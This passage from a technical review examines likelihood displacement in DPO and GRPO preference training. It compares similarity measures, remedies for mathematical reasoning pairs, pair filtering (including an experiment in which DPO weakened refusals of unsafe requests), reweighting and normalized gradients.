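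Two papers from 2026 apply similarity measures to UltraFeedback, but they judge the results mainly by the quality of the trained model's answers. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used CHES scores to remove pairs from the dataset before training Llama-3-8B with DPO. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, was 9.4% for ordinary DPO, 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs, and 6.2% when they kept half.

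These results do not contradict the percentile experiment, because filtering could have reduced the fall in the chosen response's probability and still made the model worse, particularly if that fall was benign. Filtering also halved the training data, and no comparison run removed the same number of pairs at random. The ordinary DPO model was a published checkpoint, so other training settings may also have differed.

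Pang and colleagues also found that computing the score for 60,000 pairs took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, longer than the 40 minutes needed to train on the full dataset.

Pang and colleagues also tried sentence embeddings, which come closer to semantic similarity in the sense used by *DPO-Shift* and others. A separate embedding model, BGE, turns each response into one vector, and the distance between the two vectors measures how far apart the responses are in meaning. They compared this distance with the gap between the quality ratings that come with UltraFeedback. Pairs with closer ratings tended to be further apart in meaning, the opposite of what they expected. They suspect a limitation of the embedding model. Another possibility is that two good answers to an open question often have little content in common.

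Chen and colleagues measured similarity by the gap in log-probability between the two responses under the reference model. They removed all pairs with a gap of 3 or less before running DPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The length-controlled win rate fell for both Mistral models and rose for both Llama models, by less than 0.4 points in each case. They suggest that the CHES score might separate pairs more accurately, but they did not try it.

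A small likelihood gap may not mark the pairs most at risk. Every pair starts DPO with the same $\sigma$, regardless of its gap. The gap also depends heavily on length. If each token lowers the log-probability by 0.5 on average, the 215 extra tokens in the rejected birdhouse solution create a gap of over 100. Chen and colleagues' rule would then keep this pair as clean, although it has one of the highest CHES scores in the dataset.

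### The measures compared

"Symmetric" in the table means that swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves the value unchanged.

| Measure | What it needs | What it catches | Symmetric | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHES score | Hidden embeddings from the model being trained | Aligned embeddings, especially with a longer rejected response | No | Matched the order of the falls on UltraFeedback, with similar findings on AlpacaFarm |
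| Length-normalized CHES score | The same embeddings and the two lengths | Responses of the same kind, such as two refusals | No | Chosen responses fell even in the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs |
| Difference in length | The two texts | A longer rejected response | No | Not among Razin and colleagues' baselines |
| Normalized edit distance | The two texts | Shared wording in the same order | Yes | Fitted the GPT-2 experiment but did not predict the fall on ordinary data |
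| Inner product of last hidden embeddings | Hidden embeddings from the model being trained | Similar internal states after the full responses | Yes | Did not predict the fall |
| Sentence-embedding distance | A separate embedding model | Similar meaning | Yes | Pang and colleagues compared it with quality ratings and win rates, not with the fall |
| Likelihood gap | Log-probabilities from the reference model | Nearly equal probability | Yes | Removing small-gap pairs barely changed win rates for Chen and colleagues |

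## Mathematics and reasoning pairs

Razin and colleagues compared their measures on general instruction data, where the two responses in a pair usually differ in wording throughout. Mathematics problems can produce much more similar pairs, because a right and a wrong solution may follow the same steps and differ in a single number. If shared text lowers the chosen response's probability anywhere, it should do so in these pairs.

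A fall in chosen-response probability is also riskier in mathematics than in open-ended tasks such as writing a poem, because a sum has only one correct answer. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) argue in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* that reasoning tasks have far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones. If the lost probability spread evenly over all other responses, almost all of it would go to wrong ones.

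Models don't spread the probability lost by a chosen solution evenly over other responses. A correct solution has many paraphrases that end in the same correct answer, and the model's accuracy is their total probability. One solution can therefore lose probability without reducing accuracy if its paraphrases gain what it loses. This means displacement can be harmless in mathematics too, although fewer alternative responses are acceptable there.

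### A solution with one wrong step

In one example problem, a box holds 6 rolls, Mia buys 4 boxes and eats 5 rolls, and the question is how many are left. The chosen solution is "4 boxes hold 24 rolls. Eating 5 leaves 19." The rejected solution is "4 boxes hold 28 rolls. Eating 5 leaves 23," which gets the multiplication wrong and carries the error into the final answer.

The table applies the analysis behind the suffix theorem to this pair. The probabilities are invented, and the changes are for one small DPO step and omit the constant factor $C$. Each word or number counts as one token.

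| Token | Probability in chosen | Probability in rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 boxes hold | same | same | 0 | 0 |
| 24 / 28 | 0.90 | 0.05 | +0.15 | −1.85 |
| rolls | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Eating | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| leaves | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 19 / 23 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Whole response | | | −0.11 | −2.25 |

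(For the shared words, the calculation assumes one alternative token. For the last number, it gives the other solution's number and a third token 0.05 each.)

Training raises the probability of the number tokens and lowers that of the connecting words. The model already assigned 24 a high probability, so it has little room to rise. The probability of the final answer, 19, hardly changes because it is already high once the model has written 24.

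At words that both responses share, DPO in effect trains the model to continue the right solution as if it had just made the mistake. Suppose "Eating" is less likely after the wrong number, 28, than after the correct one, 24, because the model sometimes stops after 28 and writes "Wait". The DPO update then makes "Wait" more likely after 24 as well. If the model sometimes writes "After" instead, as in "After eating 5, 19 are left", the change does no harm.

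If the rejected solution had the correct product but then gave 18 instead of 19, the two solutions would be more alike, but no shared words would follow the error. Under this analysis, the chosen solution would gain probability.

### Early results with an SFT term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, gave early evidence that DPO works poorly on such pairs. They used Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023, and the training problems of GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school-level word problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, up to 10 pairs per problem. They then compared DPO with a version that adds an SFT term for the chosen solution. They repeated the experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice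 science questions. The table gives accuracy in percent after one round:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

Further rounds, each with new pairs from the latest model, raised accuracy to 81.6% on GSM8K and 20.8% on MATH.

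On GSM8K, the chosen solutions' log-probability fell under DPO, especially after SFT, and rose when the SFT term was added. Pang, Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the gap in accuracy. The other results suggest a weaker link between chosen log-probability and accuracy. On MATH, DPO slightly raised the chosen log-probability without improving accuracy, while on GSM8K it improved accuracy by 6 points even though the chosen log-probability fell. Besides preventing a fall, the SFT term trains the model on correct solutions, and that training alone improved GSM8K accuracy by almost 10 points.

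They did not measure how similar the paired solutions were, but one of their curves shows that the solutions were coupled. When they ran SFT on the chosen solutions alone, the log-probability of the rejected solutions rose almost as much as that of the chosen ones. Positive gradient inner products would produce this effect, but the result doesn't show that chosen-response probability fell more steeply for more similar pairs.

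The SFT term in this loss has little effect at first but matters more as the margin grows, because DPO's weight on each gradient shrinks. The term divides the chosen log-probability by the length of the solution, so for a 200-token solution it adds 0.005 to the weight on the chosen gradient. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ starts with a weight of 0.05 on each gradient, so the ratio of chosen to rejected weight is initially 1.1. When the margin has grown by 20, DPO's weight is down to about 0.012 and the ratio is 1.4. When it has grown by 40, the ratio is 3.8. If the chosen and rejected gradients are strongly aligned, the early ratio could easily be too low to stop the chosen log-probability from falling.

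Yuan, Cui and colleagues found a similar problem with other data. They built UltraInteract, a dataset of 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at mathematics, coding and logic problems. The attempts form trees, in which a model tries to repair each incorrect attempt in the next turn. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs together with 340,000 from UltraFeedback. They compared DPO with KTO and NCA, two losses that depend on more than the margin:

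| Training | Average of 12 tests | MATH | LeetCode (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.5 | 32.6 | 20.0 |
| DPO | 44.5 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| KTO | 48.8 | 33.2 | 18.9 |
| NCA | 48.1 | 34.2 | 14.4 |

Under DPO, the reward of the chosen responses, $\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, fell below zero, which means they became less probable than under the reference model. This reward stayed positive under KTO and NCA. DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model failed altogether because the rewards diverged to minus infinity.

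Yuan, Cui and colleagues point out that the three losses fall in the same order whether ranked by the final reward of the chosen responses or by average score. With only three losses, that could easily be chance. DPO also raised the multi-turn mathematics score from 28.4 to 32.4, so it did not hurt performance on every task.

This experiment gives little support to the claim that similarity causes the fall in chosen-response probability. Yuan, Cui and colleagues did not measure similarity, and the probability fell even though they drew the two attempts from different models to make them more diverse. Their explanation, that there are few correct answers, addresses why a fall is harmful rather than what causes it.

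Some later evidence from the same year goes against the SFT term. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added the term to repeated rounds of DPO for models that solve problems over several turns, and performance got worse. At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probabilities were:

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| With SFT term | −126 | −222 | 96 |
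| Without SFT term | −166 | −350 | 184 |

The chosen solutions were far more probable with the term, but the model performed worse. The paper concludes that the term helps when the model is still substantially underfitted before DPO, meaning it has not learned enough from supervised examples. Llama-2-70B-Chat may have been underfitted, since it improved so much from SFT on its own correct solutions.

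Shared reasoning steps may also slow learning. According to *TPO* (2024), which trains on trees of solutions, DPO reaches a smaller reward margin when long chains of reasoning have parts in common. This agrees with the gradient analysis, in which each training step increases the margin less as the two responses become more alike.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Much of the later work on reasoning uses GRPO, with correct and incorrect answers sampled from the current model in place of chosen and rejected responses. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* shows that this closely resembles DPO. If a share $c$ of the answers is correct, each correct answer has weight $w^+=\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$ and each incorrect one has weight $w^-=\sqrt{c/(1-c)}$. With six correct answers out of eight, the weights are 0.58 and 1.73. Both groups have a total weight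 of 3.46, so GRPO balances the upward and downward pushes as DPO does, but here it concentrates the downward push on two answers.

The researchers tested for lazy likelihood displacement in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each question from each model and kept the questions whose answers included both right and wrong ones. For each question, they made one GRPO update, recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and then reset the model. Many changes were close to zero, and for the DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, a significant portion were negative.

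The questions with the smallest changes had incorrect answers that were nearly right, or that had the right result in the wrong format. One such question is how many primes below 30 are odd. The correct answer lists the primes and the odd numbers, and counts nine that appear in both lists. The incorrect answer does the same but leaves 29 out of the odd numbers, so it counts eight. GRPO penalizes every token of the incorrect answer equally, including the correct list of primes.

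To predict which questions are affected, the paper defines the group weighted hidden embedding score (GWHES). For correct answer $i$, with hidden embeddings $h^+_{i,k}$, it is

$$w^-\sum_{j}\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h^+_{i,k},h^-_{j,k'}\rangle\;-\;w^+\sum_{i'}\sum_{k,k''}\alpha^+_{k,k''}\langle h^+_{i,k},h^+_{i',k''}\rangle$$

where $j$ runs over the incorrect answers and $i'$ over the correct ones. This is the group version of the formula behind the CHES score, with the coefficients $\alpha$ left in.

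The test was whether the questions with the highest scores were also those with the smallest changes. The table gives the overlap between the two lists:

| Model | Questions | Overlap in top 10 | By chance | Overlap in top 15 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 57 | 50% | 17.5% | 75% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47 | 60% | 21.3% | 75% | 31.9% |

The score is clearly informative, and unlike the 2024 studies, this one measured similarity and displacement on the same mathematics problems. But random ranking was the only baseline. GWHES also depends on answer lengths, the share of correct answers and the probability the model assigned to each token, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of embedding similarity.

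The paper's remedy uses the same formula to find the tokens responsible. The negative token hidden reward (NTHR) of a token in an incorrect answer is its contribution to the downward push on all the correct answers:

$$s_{j,k'}=\sum_i\sum_k\alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h^+_{i,k},h^-_{j,k'}\rangle$$

If a token's value exceeds a threshold, training reduces the penalty on that token. The threshold is based on how strongly the tokens in the correct answers support one another. In the question about primes, the high-value tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to correct steps.

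In the one-update experiment, removing the penalty from these tokens gave the correct answers a larger gain on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. This is good evidence that NTHR finds tokens that hold the correct answers back. The effect on accuracy after full training was smaller:

| Model | Average of five tests, GRPO | With NTHR | MATH500 alone |
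|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.72 | 12.66 | 33.8 → 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.96 | 28.48 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 | 71.8 → 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 37.80 | 39.60 | 72.4 → 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | 36.30 | 66.6 → 65.6 |

These gains are less certain than the averages make them look. Two of the five tests, AIME24 and AMC, are so short that one question changes the test score by 3.3 and 2.5 points, respectively. The 3B model's gain comes almost entirely from one more correct answer on AIME24 and five more on AMC, while its score on MATH500, which has 500 questions, fell by a point.

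Dropping all penalties and training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on correct answers lowered its average from 41.14 to 39.84. On some questions, the correct answers even gained less probability than under ordinary GRPO.

A follow-up, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer factual questions by calling a search engine. Correct and incorrect responses often overlap in the first action, a search query, which can be good even if the final answer is wrong. By step 140 of training, about 60% of incorrect answers began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's query. GRPO penalized these queries along with the rest of the incorrect answer, and the log-probability of the first action fell faster than that of the second. Between steps 120 and 140, correct answers lost probability on more than half of the questions tested, and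 training collapsed soon afterwards.

The overlap between right and wrong answers rose during the same steps as the fall in probability accelerated, which is expected if similarity causes the fall. But many other things change during training, and the paper identifies a second cause, the low probability of text the model writes after reading unfamiliar search results.

Its remedy, LLDS, penalizes tokens that have become less probable since the last update. The penalty applies only to answers that GRPO does not push down, and only to actions whose total log-probability has fallen. A weak penalty delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and one 20 times as strong prevented it. Averaged over seven question-answering tests, the share of exact answers rose from 0.350 with GRPO to 0.480 with LLDS for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.312 to 0.360 for Qwen2.5-3B. A lighter penalty on the tokens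 of the final answer raised the smaller model's share to 0.440. The GRPO figures come from the best point before collapse. These gains are much larger than NTHR's, but they come mostly from keeping training stable, and LLDS does not use similarity.

*ANCORA* (2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which GRPO samples only a few of the possible wrong answers and lowers their probability sharply, when ideally it would lower the probability of all wrong answers slightly. Correct answers that share "parameter-space structure" with the sampled wrong ones then lose probability too. Similarity still determines which correct answers are affected, but the small sample explains why the penalty is so concentrated. *ANCORA* mistakenly attributes the original finding to groups with only wrong answers. The experiment used mixed groups, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer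 has the same reward.

### Comparing single steps and single tokens

If text after the error causes the fall, one remedy is to leave it out. A step-level pair puts the shared steps into the prompt and compares only the next step. This helps because it cuts off the text after that step. Moving the shared beginning into the prompt has no effect by itself, since the beginning cancels in DPO's margin either way. In the rolls example, if both solutions ended after the first sentence, the chosen response's change would be +0.15 instead of −0.11, and the margin would still grow by 2.00, compared with 2.14 for the full solutions.

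Finding the place to cut is difficult. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the token at which a wrong solution becomes very unlikely to recover. They had the model complete each solution 64 times from every token. A critical token is the first one from which no completion reaches the right answer, as long as at most a few completions from any later token do. In one example the critical token is "owed", and replacing it with "paid" would often have led to a correct solution.

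In 65% of 100 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, the critical token differed from the token that people had marked as the error. For MATH problems, the figure was 87%, and the critical token came before the marked error more often than after it. When the researchers forced the model to choose another token at that point, it solved about 30% of the problems on the first attempt and over 90% within 64 attempts. A solution therefore often goes wrong well before the wrong number appears, and comparing two texts number by number would miss that earlier point.

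Completing every solution 64 times from each token takes far too much computation for a training set. Lin and colleagues instead fine-tune one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones. A token is probably critical if the first copy assigns it a low probability and the second assigns it a high one. On GSM8K, this can take as little as 0.002% of the computation that repeated completion requires. Their method, cDPO, uses scores from this comparison to concentrate the penalty on the critical tokens of the rejected solution.

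Lin and colleagues report that cDPO was more accurate than other versions of DPO, including one with an SFT term, on GSM8K and MATH500 for Llama-3 8B and 70B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. They motivate the method with a claim from earlier studies that similar wording lowers the probability of correct solutions. The higher accuracy shows that cDPO's choice of tokens is useful, but it is only indirect evidence about displacement.

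Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, look for the moment when a solution starts to go wrong, even if the model could still recover. They estimate the chance of success before and after each token from 64 completions, and call a token a cliff if the chance drops by more than

$$0.1+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates. In one solution by Llama-3.1-8B, the cliff is a 7 in the factorization of 1,092, where the model should have written 3. From there it reaches 22 instead of 25.

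On the school-level problems of GSM1K, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time when wrong solutions were restarted just before the first cliff, compared with 23% when it had to keep the cliff token. Almost a third of solutions with a cliff still ended correctly, often because the model detected a problem and changed its approach.

Ko and colleagues then ran DPO on pairs in which each response is a single token, a method they call Cliff-DPO. They credit Abdin and colleagues (2024) with an earlier version of the idea. These pairs have no shared suffix, which removes that cause of displacement. Displacement can still occur, because one-token responses also lost probability in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

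Cliff-DPO improved accuracy on three benchmarks, but it helped much less at cliffs where the model had been almost certain of the bad token, likely because training has to change the probabilities more there. If the bad token has a probability of 0.99 and the better one 0.005, the margin must grow by 5.3 before the model prefers the better one. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, it only has to grow by about 0.5. Near-certain cliffs made up 9% of cliffs for Llama-3.2-1B and 48% for Qwen3-8B, and their share grew with model size within both families. One-token pairs may therefore become less useful as models get larger. Finding them also takes a lot of computation, since the completions for 1,610 solutions took about 4,000 hours on A100 processors.

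*Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (October 2026) applies the same idea to questions about images. Its method, PACE, gives each token its own share of the reward or penalty. In a case study of a wrong answer about a chart, PACE puts most of the penalty on the values that the model read from the chart and little on its general planning, which the paper describes as sparing the correct parts of the reasoning. The example also shows how hard it is to tell which tokens caused an error. The model read 58.09% and 44.00% and answered 51.05, while the expected answer was 51.04. The mean of the two readings is 51.045, so if the question asked for a mean, the readings may have been right and the answers may differ only in rounding.

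## Filtering and reweighting pairs by similarity

Methods that adjust the penalty token by token must identify the tokens that matter. Leaving the most similar pairs out of training is simpler because it requires only one score per pair. In 2024, Razin and colleagues used the CHES score to filter the refusal data on which DPO had made two models comply with more unsafe requests.

### The CHES filter

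The filter runs once, before training:

1. Pass each prompt with each of its two responses through the model that DPO is about to train, and record the hidden embeddings.
2. Average the embeddings of each response and compute the pair's length-normalized CHES score.
3. Rank the pairs by score.
4. Keep the lowest-scoring 5% and run ordinary DPO on them.

The loss stays the same. The scores describe the model before DPO, so they may become outdated during a long run.

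### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues took 450 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and dropped 15 that lacked either a human-labelled refusal or a human-labelled non-refusal. They used 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts, for training and kept about 65 for testing. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a reward model called PairRM ranked the two responses when they had the same label.

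Most of the pairs consisted of two refusals. For example, one prompt was a request for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Llama refused in both responses and ended each with the same offer to help with something else, but after DPO it wrote the email.

DPO cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts by more than half and Gemma's by about a third, with similar drops on the test prompts. Breaking the ties at random instead of with PairRM gave similar results, so PairRM's ranking of refusals did not cause the drops.

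The learning rate may have made the damage worse. Razin and colleagues tried five values for each model and chose the largest that still reduced the loss. This was $5\times10^{-6}$, 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback experiment.

They compared the filter with two other remedies. One added an SFT term to the DPO loss on the full dataset. The other replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled ones from a variety of other models, always pairing a refusal with a compliant response. The table gives the average change in the chosen log-probability:

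| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell steeply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose, and by more than with the SFT term |

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results. Beyond that, refusal rates dropped, as they did on the full dataset.

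### More refusals from less probable refusals

The bottom row of the table is odd because the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability, even though the filter is supposed to remove the pairs that cause likelihood displacement. Their log-probability fell by 27.7, which divides a response's probability by about a trillion. The SFT term made the chosen responses much more probable but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

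The meaning of this row depends on which responses the average covers. According to the caption, the average is over "the training sets", which could mean the 18 or so pairs that the filter kept or all 370. The 18 or so pairs are more likely, because Razin and colleagues cite the row for human-labelled pairs as evidence that training on those pairs causes no displacement, and they define displacement in terms of the data that the model trains on. If each row covers its own training data, displacement occurred even in the pairs with the lowest scores. If this row covers all 370 pairs, most of the fall could be in responses left out of the filtered run, and the 18 or so chosen responses that were kept might even have gained probability.

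On either reading, the model refused more often while the refusals in its data became far less probable. This is possible because the refusal rate depends on the total probability of all refusals, and there are many ways to refuse. If the probability lost by one refusal moves to other refusals, displacement is benign. The filter therefore seems to change where the lost probability goes more than it prevents the loss.

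The analysis of one-token responses suggests why. DPO moves the hidden embedding towards the chosen token and away from the rejected one, so the effect depends on how the two differ. If the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies, the difference points away from compliance, and other refusals are likely to gain probability. If both refuse, they differ only in wording or tone, so training on the pair does nothing to keep probability on refusals. The lowest-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant response, so training on them would push the model towards refusing in general.

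This is still a conjecture for longer responses, since the theory does not predict which of them gain probability. Recording the log-probabilities of a fixed set of other refusals and compliant responses during training would help. The average for the full dataset also includes prompts where both responses complied. For those prompts, the chosen response was itself harmful, so a fall in its probability is not necessarily bad.

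### Did similarity make the difference?

The filter also shortened training, from about 12 updates on the full dataset to two on the lowest-scoring 15% and one on the lowest-scoring 5%. Refusal rates began to drop once the subset exceeded 15%, which could be because the added pairs were more similar or because training lasted longer. A comparison with a random subset of the same size would help separate these explanations, but Razin and colleagues did not include one.

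A single update can still change a model a lot at this learning rate. The optimizer was RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. With the usual settings, that average starts near zero, so the first update moves each parameter by about ten times the learning rate.

The IPO results are consistent with training on the filtered pairs amounting to a single update. At the start of training, DPO and IPO both give every pair the same weight, and RMSProp removes any difference in overall scale, so their first updates should be nearly identical. On the filtered pairs, the chosen log-probability fell by 45.9 for Gemma and 29.2 for Llama under IPO, within 1.5 of the DPO results. On the full dataset, where training was long enough for the two methods to diverge, it fell by 73.4 and 65.9 under IPO, which is 14 to 18 more than under DPO.

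Other runs by Razin and colleagues give better evidence that the choice of pairs matters. When they trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant responses, refusal rates dropped, as they had with the full dataset. The set of compliant pairs must have been small. If the models refused about as often in the sampled responses as in the refusal test, Llama had 80 to 95 compliant pairs, enough for three updates, and Gemma had 30 to 75, enough for two or three. Training on the lowest-scoring 15% of pairs also took about two updates, but refusal rates didn't drop. So similar amounts of training had different effects depending on the pairs.

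By the same estimate, Llama had at most about 33 pairs with one refusal and one compliant response. The lowest-scoring 15%, about 55 pairs, must then have included 20 or more pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses. The filter evidently works without removing all of these.

It is less clear that the filter needs hidden embeddings. The judge model had already labelled every response, so a natural baseline would be to keep only the pairs whose two responses have different labels. This would test the same idea, that the two responses should differ in kind. The human-labelled pairs come close to this baseline, but their responses came from other models, and the run that used them also had a lower learning rate.

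### Why the SFT term did less

Adding an SFT term with weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ to the rate at which the chosen log-probability rises. In the earlier example, the chosen gradient has norm 2, the rejected gradient has norm 3 and their cosine is 0.95. With $\beta=0.1$, the first DPO step changes the chosen log-probability by $-0.085\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The SFT term adds $4\lambda\eta$, so a weight of just over 0.02 is enough to stop the fall. Razin and colleagues tried three weights and used the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. Both are well above the weight needed in the example, so it is unsurprising that the chosen responses gained probability.

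But some of those chosen responses were compliant, perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the data for Llama, and the SFT term directly trained the model to produce them. The filter tends to discard pairs with a compliant chosen response, since both responses are of the same type. The comparison therefore doesn't show that filtering remedies displacement better than an SFT term. An SFT term on only the pairs whose chosen response is a refusal might have done as well or better.

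The refusal rates also don't show whether the models became less helpful, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Razin and colleagues mention the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but they trained the models only to refuse and did not try to preserve their helpfulness.

### The cost in data

The filter discards at least 85% of the pairs. This loss matters little if the model generates its own pairs and more prompts are easy to find. Keeping 5% of the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback would leave about 3,000. When Pang, Zhu and colleagues filtered that dataset with CHES scores, the win rate was lower even when they removed only 10% of the pairs.

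Razin and colleagues suggest that future work could use the score to choose two distinct responses from several collected for each prompt, instead of filtering finished pairs. Scoring all 28 possible pairs of eight responses takes only eight passes through the model, and no prompt is dropped. However, if a model always refuses a particular prompt, drawing more samples from it would only give more refusals. This may be why they propose drawing candidates from a diverse set of models.

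### Lowering the weight of a pair

A less drastic option is to keep every pair but give some less weight. Houliston, Pace and colleagues correct the DPO loss with an uncertainty penalty that shrinks the gradient of pairs whose ranking is uncertain, as estimated from an ensemble of models. In 2024, they tested the method on GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model, with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. It performed better overall than plain DPO and gave better responses to prompts whose chosen or rejected responses had high uncertainty.

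The gradient analysis shows what such a weight can and cannot do, since it only multiplies the factor $C$. The table applies this and two other rules to the example with norms of 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.95. The rules use different step sizes, so only the signs and the proportions within a row are comparable:

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1.7 | −3.3 | +1.6 |
| DPO at half weight | −0.85 | −1.65 | +0.8 |
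| SFT on the chosen response only | +4 | +5.7 | −1.7 |
| DPO with normalized gradients | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.25 |

Halving a pair's weight makes the chosen response's probability fall half as fast, but the model also learns the preference half as fast, so the fall per unit of margin stays the same. Filtering a pair out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. A lower weight also reduces the pair's influence on other pairs, which may matter more than the change within the pair.

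Uncertainty is also only loosely related to similarity. Suppose two solutions differ in one digit, which makes one of them wrong. If every model in the ensemble ranks the correct solution higher, the ranking is certain and the pair keeps its full weight, although the responses share nearly all their tokens. Conversely, two very different poems of about equal quality could easily have an uncertain ranking.

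### MixDPO

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues agree that DPO can go wrong on difficult pairs but object to discarding them. Their method, MixDPO, defines difficulty by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings. It orders the pairs from large gaps to small, using DPO on those with large gaps and then switching to SFT on the chosen response for those with small gaps. MixDPO scored higher than DPO and several DPO variants on three benchmarks judged by language models, with the largest gains in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

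Using SFT on a pair certainly keeps its chosen response from falling, at least for small steps. But there is a price if the pair's gradients are closely aligned. In the table, SFT raises the rejected response by more than the chosen one, and the margin shrinks by 1.7. It is no accident that DPO lowers the chosen log-probability by the same number. An SFT step along $g^+$ changes the margin by an amount proportional to

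$$\langle g^+,\,g^+-g^-\rangle=\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$$

and a DPO step along $g^+-g^-$ changes the chosen log-probability by an amount proportional to the same expression. So DPO lowers the chosen response's probability in exactly those pairs where SFT would narrow the margin. For such pairs, MixDPO would be trading the preference between the two responses for a higher probability of both.

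MixDPO may seldom face this trade-off in practice, because a small gap in quality doesn't reliably indicate that two responses are similar. Pang, Zhu and colleagues found that responses in UltraFeedback with closer ratings tended to be further apart in meaning. If both responses are good and quite different, SFT on the chosen one has an obvious benefit whether or not DPO would have lowered its probability. The improved win rates therefore support training differently on pairs of nearly equal quality, but are much weaker evidence about pairs of similar responses.

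### Normalized gradients

Yuan and colleagues propose to change the balance within each pair. Their normalized preference optimization divides each gradient by its own norm before subtracting, so that the step is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+\rVert}-\frac{g^-}{\lVert g^-\rVert}$$

The chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to $\lVert g^+\rVert(1-\rho)$ and the rejected one in proportion to $-\lVert g^-\rVert(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients. To first order, the chosen response's probability cannot fall and the rejected response's cannot rise. Both changes contain the factor $1-\rho$, so their ratio does not depend on $\rho$. In the example, 40% of any gain in margin comes from the chosen response, whether the cosine is 0.5 or 0.99.

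The rule therefore needs no similarity score or threshold. Similarity affects only the speed of learning, which is slow for near-identical pairs because $1-\rho$ is close to zero. Using larger steps to compensate would be risky, since the guarantee holds only for small steps.

It also holds only for one pair at a time and for plain gradient descent. Normalizing every pair exactly would require a separate gradient for each response, which takes a lot of extra computation because training software normally computes only the total gradient for the batch.

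Yuan and colleagues suggest normalization as a possible design, based on their analysis. The best evidence for the idea is that the chosen-response probability stays steadier under Chen, Wu and colleagues' reward calibration, which is designed to produce the same ratio of weights.

### Sparse preference optimization

Yuan and colleagues also propose sparse preference optimization, which builds on their token-by-token comparison of gradients. It applies a mask so that only some tokens count towards the loss, and adds a penalty to keep the number of those tokens small.

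The earlier example of a shared suffix shows how this could help. The token at which the responses differ added 2.00 to the margin in one step, and each shared token after it added 0.08. If every unmasked token incurs a penalty, the differing token is worth keeping at a much higher penalty than a shared token is. With 50 shared tokens in the suffix, the chosen log-probability fell by 1.30. Masking them would leave only the differing token's increase of 0.70, but would reduce the gain in margin from 6.00 to 2.00. Most of that lost margin came from making the shared text less probable in the rejected response, which teaches the model little about the preference.

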